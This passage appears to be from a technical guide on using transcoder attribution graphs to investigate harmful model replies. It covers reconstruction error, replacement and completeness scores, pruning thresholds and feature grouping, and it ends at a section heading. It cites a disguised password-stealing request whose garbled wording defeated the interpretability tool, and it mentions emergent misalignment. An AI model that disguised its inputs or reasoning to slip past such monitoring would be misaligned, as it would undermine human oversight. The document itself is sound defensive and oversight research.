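Published error figures are averages over many thousands of tokens of ordinary text, and a harmful prompt may be very different from that text. Suppose a transcoder has an error of 11 percent on a test set, and someone replaces 1 percent of the tokens with tokens from scrambled requests, on which the error is 80 percent. If the outputs vary equally in both groups, the average error rises only to 11.7 percent, even though the transcoder is close to useless on the scrambled requests.

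Ameisen and colleagues describe such a case. In a prompt with mixed-up capitals and some garbled words, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for an office macro that would find and steal passwords. The model refused, and refusal features were active just before its reply. But on the garbled words, almost all the nodes were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the prompt was too unlike ordinary text for the CLT to predict the model's activity. People who want harmful output often disguise their requests, so investigators should expect such prompts.

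The training text also matters. The research model had no chat training, so its CLT was trained only on general text. For Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues mixed in data from the model's later training. Many open dictionaries lack such data. Draye and colleagues trained their Llama CLT on web pages, and the Gemma 3 and Llama transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined are for base models, which have had no chat training. General text contains almost none of the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's, and presumably few refusals of harmful requests.

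*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared sparse autoencoders made for a Gemma base model with copies trained further on chat conversations, applying both to the chat model. A sparse autoencoder resembles a transcoder but reconstructs a model's activity at one point instead of predicting a layer's output from its input. The two versions did about equally well on general text, but the chat-trained version better reconstructed the "refusal direction", the direction in the model's activity associated with refusing. The cosine similarity with the true direction, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.98 for the chat-trained version and 0.86 for the base version. Squaring these numbers shows that the base version missed about 26 percent of the direction and the chat-trained version about 4 percent.

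Chat training also seems to create features that a base model lacks. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) used a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on a base model and its chat version together, to find features specific to the chat version. Some of these features represent requests for harmful instructions, and one represents the model having just refused. A dictionary trained only on the base model would probably not have learned them.

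Base dictionaries can still be useful for studying harmful behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applied a dictionary from GPT-4o's base model to later versions of the model and found features that control emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also used a base dictionary on a chat model and found a group of refusal features, including one that writes the opening token of a refusal. But that dictionary explained only half the variance on the questions tested. A search of all 32,768 features found no comparable marker for made-up answers, though the study warns that a missing feature does not mean the model has no such signal.

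None of these four studies used transcoders, so the sizes of their effects may not apply to transcoders, but the warning about missing features very probably does. If a graph of a harmful reply shows no refusal features, the model may not have represented the request as harmful, or the dictionary may have lacked a feature for that representation. These explanations would need different fixes, and a graph from a base-model dictionary can't show which is correct.

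### What to measure on the incident prompt

Because the averages are a weak guide to the error on a single output, the analyst has to measure the error again on the incident itself. The input should be the exact tokens the deployed model received, including the system prompt, the chat markers and the reply up to the target token. Leaving out the chat markers could make the replacement model's error look smaller than it was.

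The next step is to calculate the reconstruction error separately for every layer and token position. A single token has no variance, so the average output ȳ in the formula should come from a large sample of ordinary text. The result is a grid that shows where the replacement model fails. An error of 60 percent on a line of formatting may not matter much, but the same error on the words that name the weapon or the poison probably would. It also helps to measure the error on a few hundred harmless prompts in the same chat format. If the incident prompt has a larger error than nearly all of them, the published average does not apply to it. An unusual number of active features is another sign that the input is unlike the training text.

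Next, the analyst can run the full replacement model on the same tokens and record the target token's probability and rank, the KL divergence, and the difference between the logits of the target and the contrast token, all at the target position. If the deployed model preferred "Here" to "But" by 1.7 logits and the replacement model prefers it by 1.5, the features alone reproduce most of the preference. If the replacement model prefers "But", the features do not reproduce the deployed model's preference, and the cause of that preference may lie in the errors. Replacing one layer at a time shows which layers cause the change.

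When studying why the model failed to refuse, it is also useful to measure how much each MLP layer writes along the refusal direction and compare that with the transcoder's prediction. A transcoder can have a small overall error at a layer and still miss most of this component.

If a request is disguised with unusual spelling, it is useful to compare its error with the error on a plain-language version. If the error is much lower with normal spelling, the disguise caused the high error. A graph of the plain version will be much easier to read, but it does not explain the incident, because the deployed model may handle the two requests differently and may even refuse the plain one.

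Once the transcoders exist, these checks take little compute. Apart from the reference set, each check needs at most a few dozen runs of the model on one prompt. Anyone asked to accept a developer's graph can reasonably request these numbers with it.

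## Reading error nodes and scoring the graph

A large error on the incident prompt appears in the attribution graph as strong error nodes. Two scores, replacement and completeness, summarise how much of the graph depends on those nodes. Both are easy to misread, partly because tools calculate them differently.

### Why the local replacement model always matches

The local replacement model keeps the attention patterns and scaling factors from the deployed model's run on the prompt, and adds back each transcoder's error from that run. At layer ℓ and token position c, this error is the true output minus the prediction:

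e(ℓ, c) = y(ℓ, c) − ŷ(ℓ, c)

The local replacement model uses ŷ + e as its MLP output and treats e as a constant.

The match with the deployed model can be shown one layer at a time. The first layer starts from the same embeddings and attention patterns, so its transcoder receives the same input as before and makes the same prediction. Adding the error to that prediction gives the true output, so the next layer also receives the correct residual stream. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the logits.

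This argument holds regardless of the quality of the transcoders. If they predicted zero everywhere, each error would equal the whole MLP output, and the local replacement model would still match the deployed model exactly, even though its graph would contain no features. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59 percent token accuracy for a CLT on GPT-2 Small. A local replacement model made from that CLT would match GPT-2 on every token, but the features would be no better.

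*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match also holds only for the prompt that supplied the errors. Suppose one number in an MLP output is 5 and the transcoder predicts 3, so the error is 2. On a reworded prompt, the true output is 1 and the transcoder predicts 2.5. The local replacement model still adds 2 and gets 4.5, which is further from the true output than the uncorrected prediction.

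### What is known about an error node

Section 1 gave the weight of an edge as the activity of the source times the strength of the connection. Written out in full for two features, s and t, it is

A(s→t) = a(s) × Σ d(s, ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) v(t)

The sum covers the layers that s writes to before t reads from the stream. The vector d(s, ℓ) is the decoder vector that s uses for layer ℓ, and v(t) is the encoder vector of t. The matrix J describes how anything written at the source's position and layer ℓ reaches the target's position and layer. It includes the residual stream and the frozen attention patterns, but no MLP layers, because the features and errors already represent them.

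For an error node, the error itself takes the place of the activity and the decoder vectors:

A(e→t) = e(ℓ, c)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) v(t)

Because everything between the nodes is linear, software can calculate all the edges into one target with a single backward pass through the network, the operation that normally computes gradients in training. Hanna and colleagues describe the resulting edge weights as exact, which is true of the local replacement model. Edges from error nodes are as exact as edges from features, so a large error does not make the other edge weights less accurate. It accounts for a known share of each target's input and leaves that share unexplained.

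An error node has no incoming edges, but the deployed model still computed the error from the residual stream, like the rest of the MLP output, so it may well contain information from the prompt. If a path ends at an error node above the name of a poison, the name may still have been what mattered to the output.

The analyst also knows each error node's layer and position, which features it feeds, and its error vector. The vector has no label. Projecting it onto the refusal direction, as in the previous section, can show whether the transcoder missed part of a refusal signal, but not what produced the signal.

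### From edges to influence

An edge measures only the direct effect of one node on another, but a node deep in the network may affect the output through thousands of paths. To add up the effects along these paths, Ameisen and colleagues replace every edge weight with its absolute value (or set negative weights to zero). They then divide the weight of each edge by the total weight of all edges entering the same node, so that every node's input weights add up to 1. This gives a matrix A in which each row corresponds to a target node and each column to a source node.

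The entries of A are the shares of influence that travel in one step. Multiplying A by itself gives the shares that travel in two steps, a third multiplication gives three steps, and so on. The total is the influence matrix:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The series ends after finitely many terms because edges only run forward through the network. To get one number for each node, Ameisen and colleagues average the rows of B that belong to output nodes, weighting each by its token's probability. If the graph traces only one token, that token's row is enough.

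This description is a better guide for writing software than the pseudocode published with it, which multiplies B by the output weights from the wrong side. When the rows of B are targets, that product is zero for every node, because output nodes are never sources.

A small invented graph shows the calculation. Feature F1 takes 0.8 of its input from the prompt and 0.2 from error. Feature F2 takes 0.5 from F1, 0.1 from the prompt and 0.4 from error. The output takes 0.6 from F2, 0.2 from F1 and 0.2 from error. A real graph has a separate error node for each layer and position, but this example needs only one.

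| Source | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Total influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Prompt | 0 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Error | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.54 |

F1, for example, supplies 0.20 of the output's input directly and another 0.30 through F2 (0.6 × 0.5). The influences of the prompt and the error add up to 1 because every path traced backwards ends at one or the other. The influences of the features have no fixed total, since one path can pass through several features.

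Taking absolute values discards the sign of each contribution, which can overstate the influence of error nodes. Suppose a feature receives 5 from the prompt, 4 from one error node and −4 from another. The errors cancel, and the feature's activity is what the prompt alone would have produced. But the normalised matrix assigns 8/13 of the input, or 62 percent, to error. A node's total influence also doesn't show whether it pushed the model towards the harmful token or away from it.

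### The replacement and completeness scores

The replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to the prompt:

replacement = influence of prompt tokens / (influence of prompt tokens + influence of error nodes)

In the invented graph, this is 0.46. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) words the definition differently, as the fraction of paths from prompt to output that run entirely through features. Taken literally, that fraction would always be 100 percent, because no path from the prompt can enter an error node. Error nodes matter because they start separate paths.

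The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node, it takes the share of the inputs that does not come from error, then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence:

completeness = Σ influence(n) × (1 − error share of n) / Σ influence(n)

The output node has a weight of 1 and an error-free share of 0.8. F2 has a weight of 0.6 and a share of 0.6, and F1 has a weight of 0.5 and a share of 0.8. The weighted average of the shares is (0.80 + 0.36 + 0.40) / 2.10, or about 0.74.

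This average covers only nodes that have inputs. Prompt and error nodes have no inputs, and so none from error, which gives each an error-free share of 1. Including them raises completeness to (1.56 + 1) / 3.10, or about 0.83. Hanna and colleagues' library, circuit-tracer, appears to average over all nodes, which would give the higher figure. Anyone relying on the score can check their copy of the library by running it on this small graph.

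The choice of which nodes to average over matters most when a graph is bad. If the output takes all its input directly from error nodes, completeness is 0 when averaged over nodes with inputs but 0.5 when averaged over all nodes, because error nodes count as fully explained. A completeness of 0.6 could therefore be mediocre or close to the worst possible, depending on which average the software uses.

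Path length explains how one graph can have a high completeness score and a low replacement score. In the invented graph, a path from the output back to the prompt or an error node has 2.1 steps on average, which is also the total weight in the first completeness calculation. The two scores are then related by

completeness = 1 − (1 − replacement) / average number of steps

or 1 − 0.54/2.1 = 0.74. Completeness is a measure of how much error enters per step, while replacement reflects the error that has entered along the whole path. When paths are long, a modest loss at every step can leave little influence that traces back to the prompt.

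### Published scores

Ameisen and colleagues published two graphs that illustrate this. Both use 10 million features and explain why their 18-layer research model completes "Examiner interviews are available via", a stock phrase from patent letters, with "telephone".

| Surrogate | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| PLTs | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The CLT and PLT graphs have almost the same completeness, but 63 percent of the influence starts at error nodes with the PLTs, compared with 39 percent with the CLT. The formula above gives average paths of about 2.0 steps for the CLT and 2.9 for the PLTs, so most of the difference comes from the PLTs' longer paths. The CLT figures also suggest that Ameisen and colleagues averaged only over nodes with inputs, because the other convention would imply an impossible average path of less than one step. Their completeness scores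 are therefore probably not comparable with those from circuit-tracer.

Across 260 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that switching from PLTs to a CLT improved the scores more than any other change. Adding features also helped a lot, but with diminishing returns.

More recent scores are higher. Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for CLTs on GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama model. One of their GPT-2 graphs, for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77. But both models are small, and that prompt is simple. Draye and colleagues tried to train transcoders directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy. Developers therefore usually minimise the reconstruction error and hope that this improves the replacement score.

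Length affects the scores too. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* calculated both scores for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns and found that they rose with length. That study used sparse autoencoders and averaged feature activity over whole turns. It suggests that longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or that individual prompt tokens may account for less of the influence, but it tests neither explanation. An investigator with a harmful reply from late in a long chat should compare its graph's scores with those from equally long chats, not with those from a one-line prompt.

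A score also depends on which version of the graph it describes. Scores are usually highest before pruning, because Ameisen and colleagues count the influence of removed nodes as error. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses versions of both scores from the website Neuronpedia that give credit only to features the analyst has placed in labelled groups. In the invented graph, keeping F2 but leaving out F1 would reduce the replacement score from 0.46 to 0.06, because most of the prompt's influence passes through F1. This kind of score is more useful for judging a simplified diagram, because it accounts for what the diagram leaves out.

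A graph can score perfectly without anyone understanding it. A surrogate that kept every neuron of the original MLP layers would have no error and score 1 on both measures, but its graph would be as hard to read as the network itself. Every feature counts as an explanation in these scores, even if nobody can interpret it or its label is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues regard the gap between their labels and what features represent as another major source of error, and neither score measures it.

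Scores are also easier to raise when more features are active on each token, because the transcoder can use more features to reconstruct the output. Developers should therefore report the number of active features alongside any replacement score.

### What reconstruction errors contain

Most research on whether errors are random noise concerns sparse autoencoders, whose errors researchers often call "dark matter". In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels and colleagues used a linear formula to predict each error from the autoencoder's input. They could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90 percent of the variation in its length. Random noise, which an analyst might reasonably ignore, would have been unpredictable.

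Engels and colleagues suspect that the predictable half of the error consists largely of features the dictionary has not learned, and that the autoencoder introduces some of the remaining error. They found fewer unlearned features in the unpredictable part, but it still affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size.

They also found that larger autoencoders mostly had trouble with the same passages as smaller ones. If transcoders behave similarly, an investigator whose incident prompt has an unusually large error may not gain much by switching to a larger transcoder trained on the same data. Training the transcoder on text that resembles the prompt might help more.

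It is less clear whether errors do more damage than noise of the same size. In *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological* (2024), Wes Gurnee replaced activity inside GPT-2 Small with either an autoencoder's reconstruction of it or a random vector equally far from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities about two to four and a half times as much as the random vectors did, measured by KL divergence.

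*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) objects to the comparison because a model's activity varies much more in some directions than in others, and purely random noise falls mostly in directions the model hardly uses. When Lee and Heimersheim compared the errors with random changes that looked more like real activity, the errors no longer had an unusually large effect. This removes the evidence that errors are exceptionally harmful, but in this comparison they still affect the output about as much as other realistic changes of the same size.

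In these experiments, leaving out an error removes whatever information it held, but it also gives later layers an input unlike any they saw in training, which could disrupt them even if the error held nothing useful. A big drop in performance therefore doesn't prove that the errors contain an important missing concept. A local replacement model keeps the errors, so only the information they hold matters to someone reading the graph.

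The effect of an error depends on where it occurs. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used separate autoencoders for the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, and removing the residual-stream errors did much more damage than removing the others. A residual-stream error can affect everything that earlier layers have written, while an MLP error affects only what one layer adds, so this result offers limited reassurance about transcoder graphs, which have error nodes only for MLP outputs. Transcoders also have a harder task than autoencoders, since they must imitate a computation as well as represent its result, so the proportions that Engels and colleagues found may not hold for them.

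### Signs that the error is too large

Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to compare methods and to flag prompts on which their method works badly, but they set no passing score. A sensible first step is to calculate the replacement score for the harmless chat prompts that served as a reference for the reconstruction error, using the same transcoders and software as for the incident prompt and conversations of similar length. If nearly all of them score higher than the incident prompt, the incident's graph is unusually weak, whatever its score.

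A graph can score well overall and still explain an important feature poorly, so the inputs of each feature that the explanation relies on are also worth checking. If a feature labelled "comply with the request" gets 70 percent of its input from error nodes, the graph explains little about why that feature was active, even if the average over the whole graph is 20 percent.

The scores ignore signs, so the analyst should also calculate signed contributions. In the local replacement model, the logit difference between the target token and the contrast token is the sum of positive and negative contributions that can be traced back to prompt tokens and error nodes, plus fixed bias terms. Suppose the model prefers "Here" to "But" by 1.7 logits. If the prompt contributes 0.3 and the error nodes 1.4, the preference is mostly unexplained. If the prompt contributes 2.1 and the error nodes −0.4, the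 features account for more than the full preference, and the errors weakened it. The first graph cannot support a claim about why the model complied, but the second might, even if its replacement score is no higher.

A missing path from the prompt to the output is another warning sign, but it can have more than one cause. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) detects faulty reasoning using features of attribution graphs, including the total influence of error nodes and the length of the shortest path from any prompt token to the output. It hypothesises that a very long or missing path means the model is ignoring its instructions. But the path could also be missing because the transcoder failed somewhere along it. An investigator who sees no path from a user's request to a harmful reply should rule out transcoder failure before concluding that the request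 played no part.

A graph with large errors can still be partly useful. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its influence starts at error nodes, but Ameisen and colleagues found interesting mechanisms in graphs that contained error nodes. For example, the graph for the garbled macro request can support the claim that refusal features contributed to the output, if an intervention on the deployed model confirms it. The graph can't show which words in the request activated those features, or that nothing hidden in the errors mattered more.

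## Pruning the graph and setting the thresholds

Even a graph with few error nodes is unreadable until software has removed most of it. The usual method, from Ameisen and colleagues, removes nodes first and then edges. Both steps use the influence scores from the previous section, so they discard whatever has little influence on the output, even if an investigator would want to see it.

### The two-stage algorithm

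The first stage ranks the nodes by their total influence on the output and keeps them from the top down until they account for a chosen share of the total. This share is the node threshold, and its default is 80 percent. In the small invented graph with features F1 and F2, the ranking looks like this:

| Node | Influence | Share of total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.60 | 29% | 29% |
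| Error | 0.54 | 26% | 54% |
| F1 | 0.50 | 24% | 78% |
| Prompt | 0.46 | 22% | 100% |

The influences add up to 2.10, not 1, so an 80 percent threshold doesn't mean the graph explains 80 percent of the output.

Implementations differ on where to stop. The pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues published stops before the running total passes the threshold, while *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps the smallest set of nodes that reaches it. At a threshold of 70 percent, the first rule drops F1 and the second keeps it. One node seldom matters in a graph with hundreds. The code also has to exempt output nodes and prompt tokens from pruning, because output nodes have no influence by this measure and, at 80 percent, the first rule would remove the prompt from the example.

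The second stage prunes the edges between the surviving nodes. It rescales each node's input shares so that they again add up to 1, then multiplies each share by the influence of the receiving node to get the edge's score. It keeps the highest-scoring edges until they cover 98 percent of the total score. If all the nodes in the example survive, the edge from the prompt to F2 is the weakest of the eight, with a score of 0.06. It survives a threshold of 98 percent but not one of 95 percent.

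The pseudocode returns normalised absolute weights, so an implementation has to look up the original weights of the selected edges to tell positive edges from negative ones.

With their default thresholds, Ameisen and colleagues typically keep about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, depending on the length of the prompt. They call the thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to preserve important paths while keeping graphs small enough to interpret. Others have mostly kept these thresholds. Hanna and colleagues made them the defaults in circuit-tracer, and *Latent Planning* uses them too. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) keeps the 80 percent threshold for nodes but uses 95 percent for edges. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, uses 98 percent for edges but applies its thresholds separately to the image and text parts of the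 network.

The graph for a long prompt may lose features before either threshold applies. To avoid building a huge graph and then discarding most of it, Ameisen and colleagues can start from the output and repeatedly trace back from the most influential nodes found so far, treating the unexplored ones as errors. Circuit-tracer includes at most 7,500 feature nodes by default. At 235 active features per token, the average for Claude 3.5 Haiku's CLT, a 32-token prompt would reach that limit. An investigator with a harmful reply from a long chat should therefore check how many features were active and how many the software traced.

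### What each threshold costs

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt at four node thresholds. The prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", contains the start of another invented acronym, which the model completes with "SG".

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

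Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 removes only 28 nodes but reduces completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. The default is already in the range where each removed node reduces completeness substantially. The table also omits the replacement score, which can fall much further than completeness.

The same threshold can produce graphs of very different sizes. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used per-layer transcoders for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. At a threshold of 0.70, their graphs had about 585 features, compared with 27 nodes for the acronym. They had to lower the threshold to 0.40 to get between 40 and 80 features. Readers therefore learn little about a graph from its threshold unless its author also gives the number of nodes and the scores.

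### How pruning breaks a chain

A node can have modest influence and still be the only link between the prompt and the output. In the invented graph, F1 is nearly the only link, so removing it cuts the replacement score from 0.46 to 0.06 and completeness from 0.74 to 0.41.

Removed nodes need to be counted as error, or the replacement score can be too high. Without F1, the remaining inputs to F2 are 0.1 from the prompt and 0.4 from error. If the software rescales these to add up to 1, as it does before pruning edges, the replacement score is 0.15 instead of 0.06, because the calculation no longer includes the part that passed through F1. *DifFRACT* avoids this by reporting the attribution lost to pruning as a separate error figure.

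Ameisen and colleagues call it "chain-breaking" when the loss of one feature makes it impossible to trace a path further back. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) are more vulnerable to this than cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) because they often represent one concept with a series of similar features, each activating the next. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contains a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, which the CLT merges into features at layer 1. A reader can trace the PLT path back to the word "Copenhagen" only if every link survives pruning. If tracing back through the graph of a harmful reply leads to a feature with no visible inputs, the analyst should look for them in the unpruned graph before concluding that they are unknown.

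### What influence ranking can hide in a harmful reply

When a model complies with a harmful request, the investigator often wants to know whether it detected the harm. The evidence may be a weak refusal pathway that was outweighed by stronger ones, but pruning tends to remove weak pathways.

Suppose the model gave "Sure" a probability of 0.95 and "Sorry" 0.05, and ten refusal features each supply 5 percent of the input to "Sorry" and nothing to "Sure". Each feature then has an influence of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or roughly 0.1 percent of the total if the total is about 2. In the acronym graph, the 82 nodes that are removed when the threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.80 also have about 0.1 percent each. The default threshold would therefore probably remove all ten refusal features, although together they supply half the input to "Sorry". With circuit-tracer's default targets, "Sorry" would not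 be in the graph at all, because "Sure" alone already covers 95 percent of the probability. Tracing the difference between the two logits makes the refusal features much more likely to stay in the graph.

Negative edges cause a different problem. Measuring influence by absolute values ignores signs, so a strong refusal feature survives pruning but could look like a cause of compliance in a list of the most influential nodes. Setting negative weights to zero instead would give no influence to a refusal feature whose only effect is to lower the logit for "Sure", and would hide a feature that helped the model comply by weakening refusal features. A graph's author should report which option the software used. Neither option reveals features that other features suppressed completely, because these are not in the graph.

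Small contributions can also add up. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 removes 181 nodes from the acronym graph. If the same number of nodes in the earlier example each added 0.01 logits to the preference for "Here" over "But", together they would add 1.8 logits, which is more than the whole preference.

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, tested pruning with CLTs for two small open models. The task was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. For each prompt, they kept only the highest-ranked features and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name remained. With 200 features, an average of 43 percent remained for a Llama model and 55 percent for a Gemma model. Some of the shortfall may come from the CLTs' own errors rather than from pruning.

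Chen and colleagues also tested whether features just below the cut-off matter in combination with those above it. Accounting for these combinations raised the share from 27 to 30 percent for Llama when they kept 50 features, and made no difference when they kept 200. The improvement is small compared with the variation between prompts, so a better ranking can't make up for keeping too few features.

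Testing features one at a time can also be misleading. When Chen and colleagues ranked features by the effect of changing each one alone, going from 50 to 200 features barely brought the output closer to the original model's. They also found that CLTs are highly robust to changes in single features. Even if switching off one pruned feature changes nothing, the pruned features may still matter as a group.

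### How much of the network one output needs

Pruning assumes that a small part of the computation is enough to explain an output. Two 2026 papers by the same group tested this assumption on the network itself, without transcoders, and reached different conclusions.

In *Sparse or Dense?* (2026), Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues treated each connection through an attention head, MLP layer or the residual stream as an edge. They kept only the edges that carried the largest vectors and compared the output with the full model's. Across 13 models, the error fell roughly linearly as they added edges. For one 7-billion-parameter model, they reported that a subgraph with 30 percent of the edges could recover the most likely token. They concluded that computation in language models is generally dense.

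*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) instead compared each edge only with the others entering the same node, then built the subgraph outwards from the output by repeatedly adding the best available edge. Across ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, about 0.1 percent of the edges were enough to recover the most likely token, and about 1 percent recovered the tokens that make up the top 40 to 60 percent of the probability. Beyond that, each gain in accuracy required many more edges. The selection method can thus change the amount of computation an output seems to need by a factor of hundreds, so failing to find a small explanation is weak evidence that none exists.

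The second paper suggests 0.1 percent of the edges as the minimum size for a basically faithful circuit. This figure can't be used directly as a threshold for attribution graphs, because the paper counts a whole MLP layer at one position as a single edge, and that edge may stand for hundreds of active features. Models needed more computation when they were uncertain and when the most likely token was a rare word, although both correlations were moderate. So a harmful token sampled with a probability of 3 percent may depend on the diffuse part of the computation, which small graphs leave out. Both papers used sentences from Wikipedia, so neither shows how dense the computation is for harmful requests.

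A much smaller circuit can be enough to answer a narrow question. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. They set all MLP neurons outside a chosen group to their average activity, and found that a group of about 200 preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct form. Reproducing one preference is easier than reproducing the probabilities of every possible token, which is another reason to trace the difference between a harmful token and a safe one. The paper's "completeness" measures what is left after removing the circuit, so a perfect circuit scores 0, which matters when comparing its results with those for attribution graphs.

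### From the pruned graph to a labelled diagram

After pruning, an analyst still has to group dozens or hundreds of features into a few supernodes. In the graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts and spellings. Ameisen and colleagues put them in one supernode because only the initial D matters for the acronym and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. For a question about electronics, the same grouping might hide an important difference between them.

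There is no single rule for deciding which features belong together. Depending on the claim they want to illustrate, Ameisen and colleagues group features that respond to similar text, have similar effects on the output, or have similar connections. They generally want the features in a group to strengthen one another and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes.

The arrows between boxes are weighted averages. For a source box S and a target box T, the weight is

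A(S→T) = Σ f(t) × A(s→t) / Σ f(t)

where A(s→t) is the share of feature t's input that comes from feature s, and f(t) is the share of its input that comes from outside its own box. The upper sum runs over all pairs of features in the two boxes, and the lower one over the features in T. Suppose T has two features. The first gets all its input from outside the box, half of it from S. The second gets 80 percent of its input from the first and nothing directly from S. The arrow then has a weight of (1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0) / 1.2, or about 0.42. A simple average would give 0.25, but the second feature mostly repeats the first, so the formula gives it less weight.

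Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled numerous features when they relied on example texts alone, even in simple addition, where they could check every pair of two-digit numbers. They expected labelling to be worse for "dozens of gradations of refusal features", and suspected that labels such as "harmful request" lump together features with different roles. A box with that label may mix features that detect a dangerous topic with features that detect an intention to cause harm, and an investigator may need to know which were active.

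Grouping by hand is also slow. Patel and colleagues estimate that it takes a researcher one to two hours per graph. In 15 hand-annotated graphs, the boxes held an average of 34 features, out of roughly 585 in graphs pruned at 0.70. These are probably among the more influential features, but the diagram still omits most of the pruned graph.

Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering and found that no method covered all the groupings they needed. Patel and colleagues instead gave a language model a description of each feature and asked it to form the groups, which cost 5 to 60 cents per graph. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, this method produced a box for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97. In two of the other three, it overlooked features for that step that were present, and in the third, the pruned graph had none.

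They also tested whether another model could pick out which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a given box. It succeeded 67 percent of the time for boxes made by people and 81 percent for automatic boxes made from the 50 most influential features. The automatic method probably had an advantage because it built its boxes from the same kind of descriptions. It ignores the edges and each feature's layer and position, and its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to capture the known steps. A box can therefore be easy to recognise even if its features have different functions.

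*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) groups neurons by which input tokens activate them and which outputs they raise or lower. With 16 groups on the capitals task, standard clustering methods put neurons with completely opposite effects on the output together in 14 to 20 percent of pairs. ADAG's own method reduced this to 0.1 percent. This matters for refusals because a group containing both features that promote "Sorry" and features that suppress it can look inactive when their effects cancel out. The analyst still has to choose the number of groups.

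Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their diagrams, which leave out features such as "this is a math problem" in an addition prompt. Omitting such features is reasonable when explaining how a model adds, but riskier when explaining a harmful reply. A feature for "the user wants code" may look uninteresting and yet be the reason the model treated a request for malware as ordinary programming. An incident report should therefore score the diagram as well as the graph, counting every omitted feature as error, and list the most influential omitted features.

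### Running a threshold sweep

The thresholds are arbitrary, so an investigator should prune the same graph at several thresholds and check whether the explanation changes. This takes little extra work because most of the computation goes into calculating the edges, and circuit-tracer can save the unpruned graph to a file. Developers can give this file to a reviewer, who can prune the graph again without access to the model's weights.

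An invented sweep for a reply that complied with a harmful request might look like this:

| Node threshold | Nodes | Replacement | Path from request to target | Refusal features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 40 | 0.21 | broken | 0 of 12 |
| 0.80 | 90 | 0.34 | intact | 0 of 12 |
| 0.90 | 240 | 0.47 | intact | 5 of 12 |
| 0.95 | 450 | 0.53 | intact | 11 of 12 |
| No pruning | 3,000 | 0.58 | intact | 12 of 12 |

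At the default of 0.80, an analyst could correctly describe the path from the request to the target, but might also report that the model showed no sign of refusing. The rest of the table shows that the second claim is false.

Claims that something is present and claims that something is absent need different checks. If a path is said to explain the output, the report should give the lowest threshold at which the path is still intact and the influence rank of its weakest node. A path that appears only at 0.95 may be real, but many other nodes have more influence. A claim that the graph contains no refusal features can be tested only on the unpruned graph, and the search should use a list of refusal features drawn up beforehand from other prompts.

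The sweep should also vary the edge threshold, at least between 95 and 98 percent, because a path can lose an edge even when all its nodes remain. Each row should include the number of edges and the completeness, counting everything pruned as error. If the grouping is automatic, the analyst can rerun it at each threshold and see whether the same boxes appear. If a box splits or its label changes when a few dozen weak features are added to the graph, the explanation should not depend on that label.

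## Attention patterns and inactive features that the graph does not show

Even an unpruned attribution graph shows what information moved between token positions but not why the model attended to those positions, and it includes only active features. Either omission can determine whether a model refuses. Neither creates an error node, so neither lowers the replacement or completeness score. A graph built from transcoders with no reconstruction error would score 1 on both measures despite these omissions.

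### What frozen attention hides

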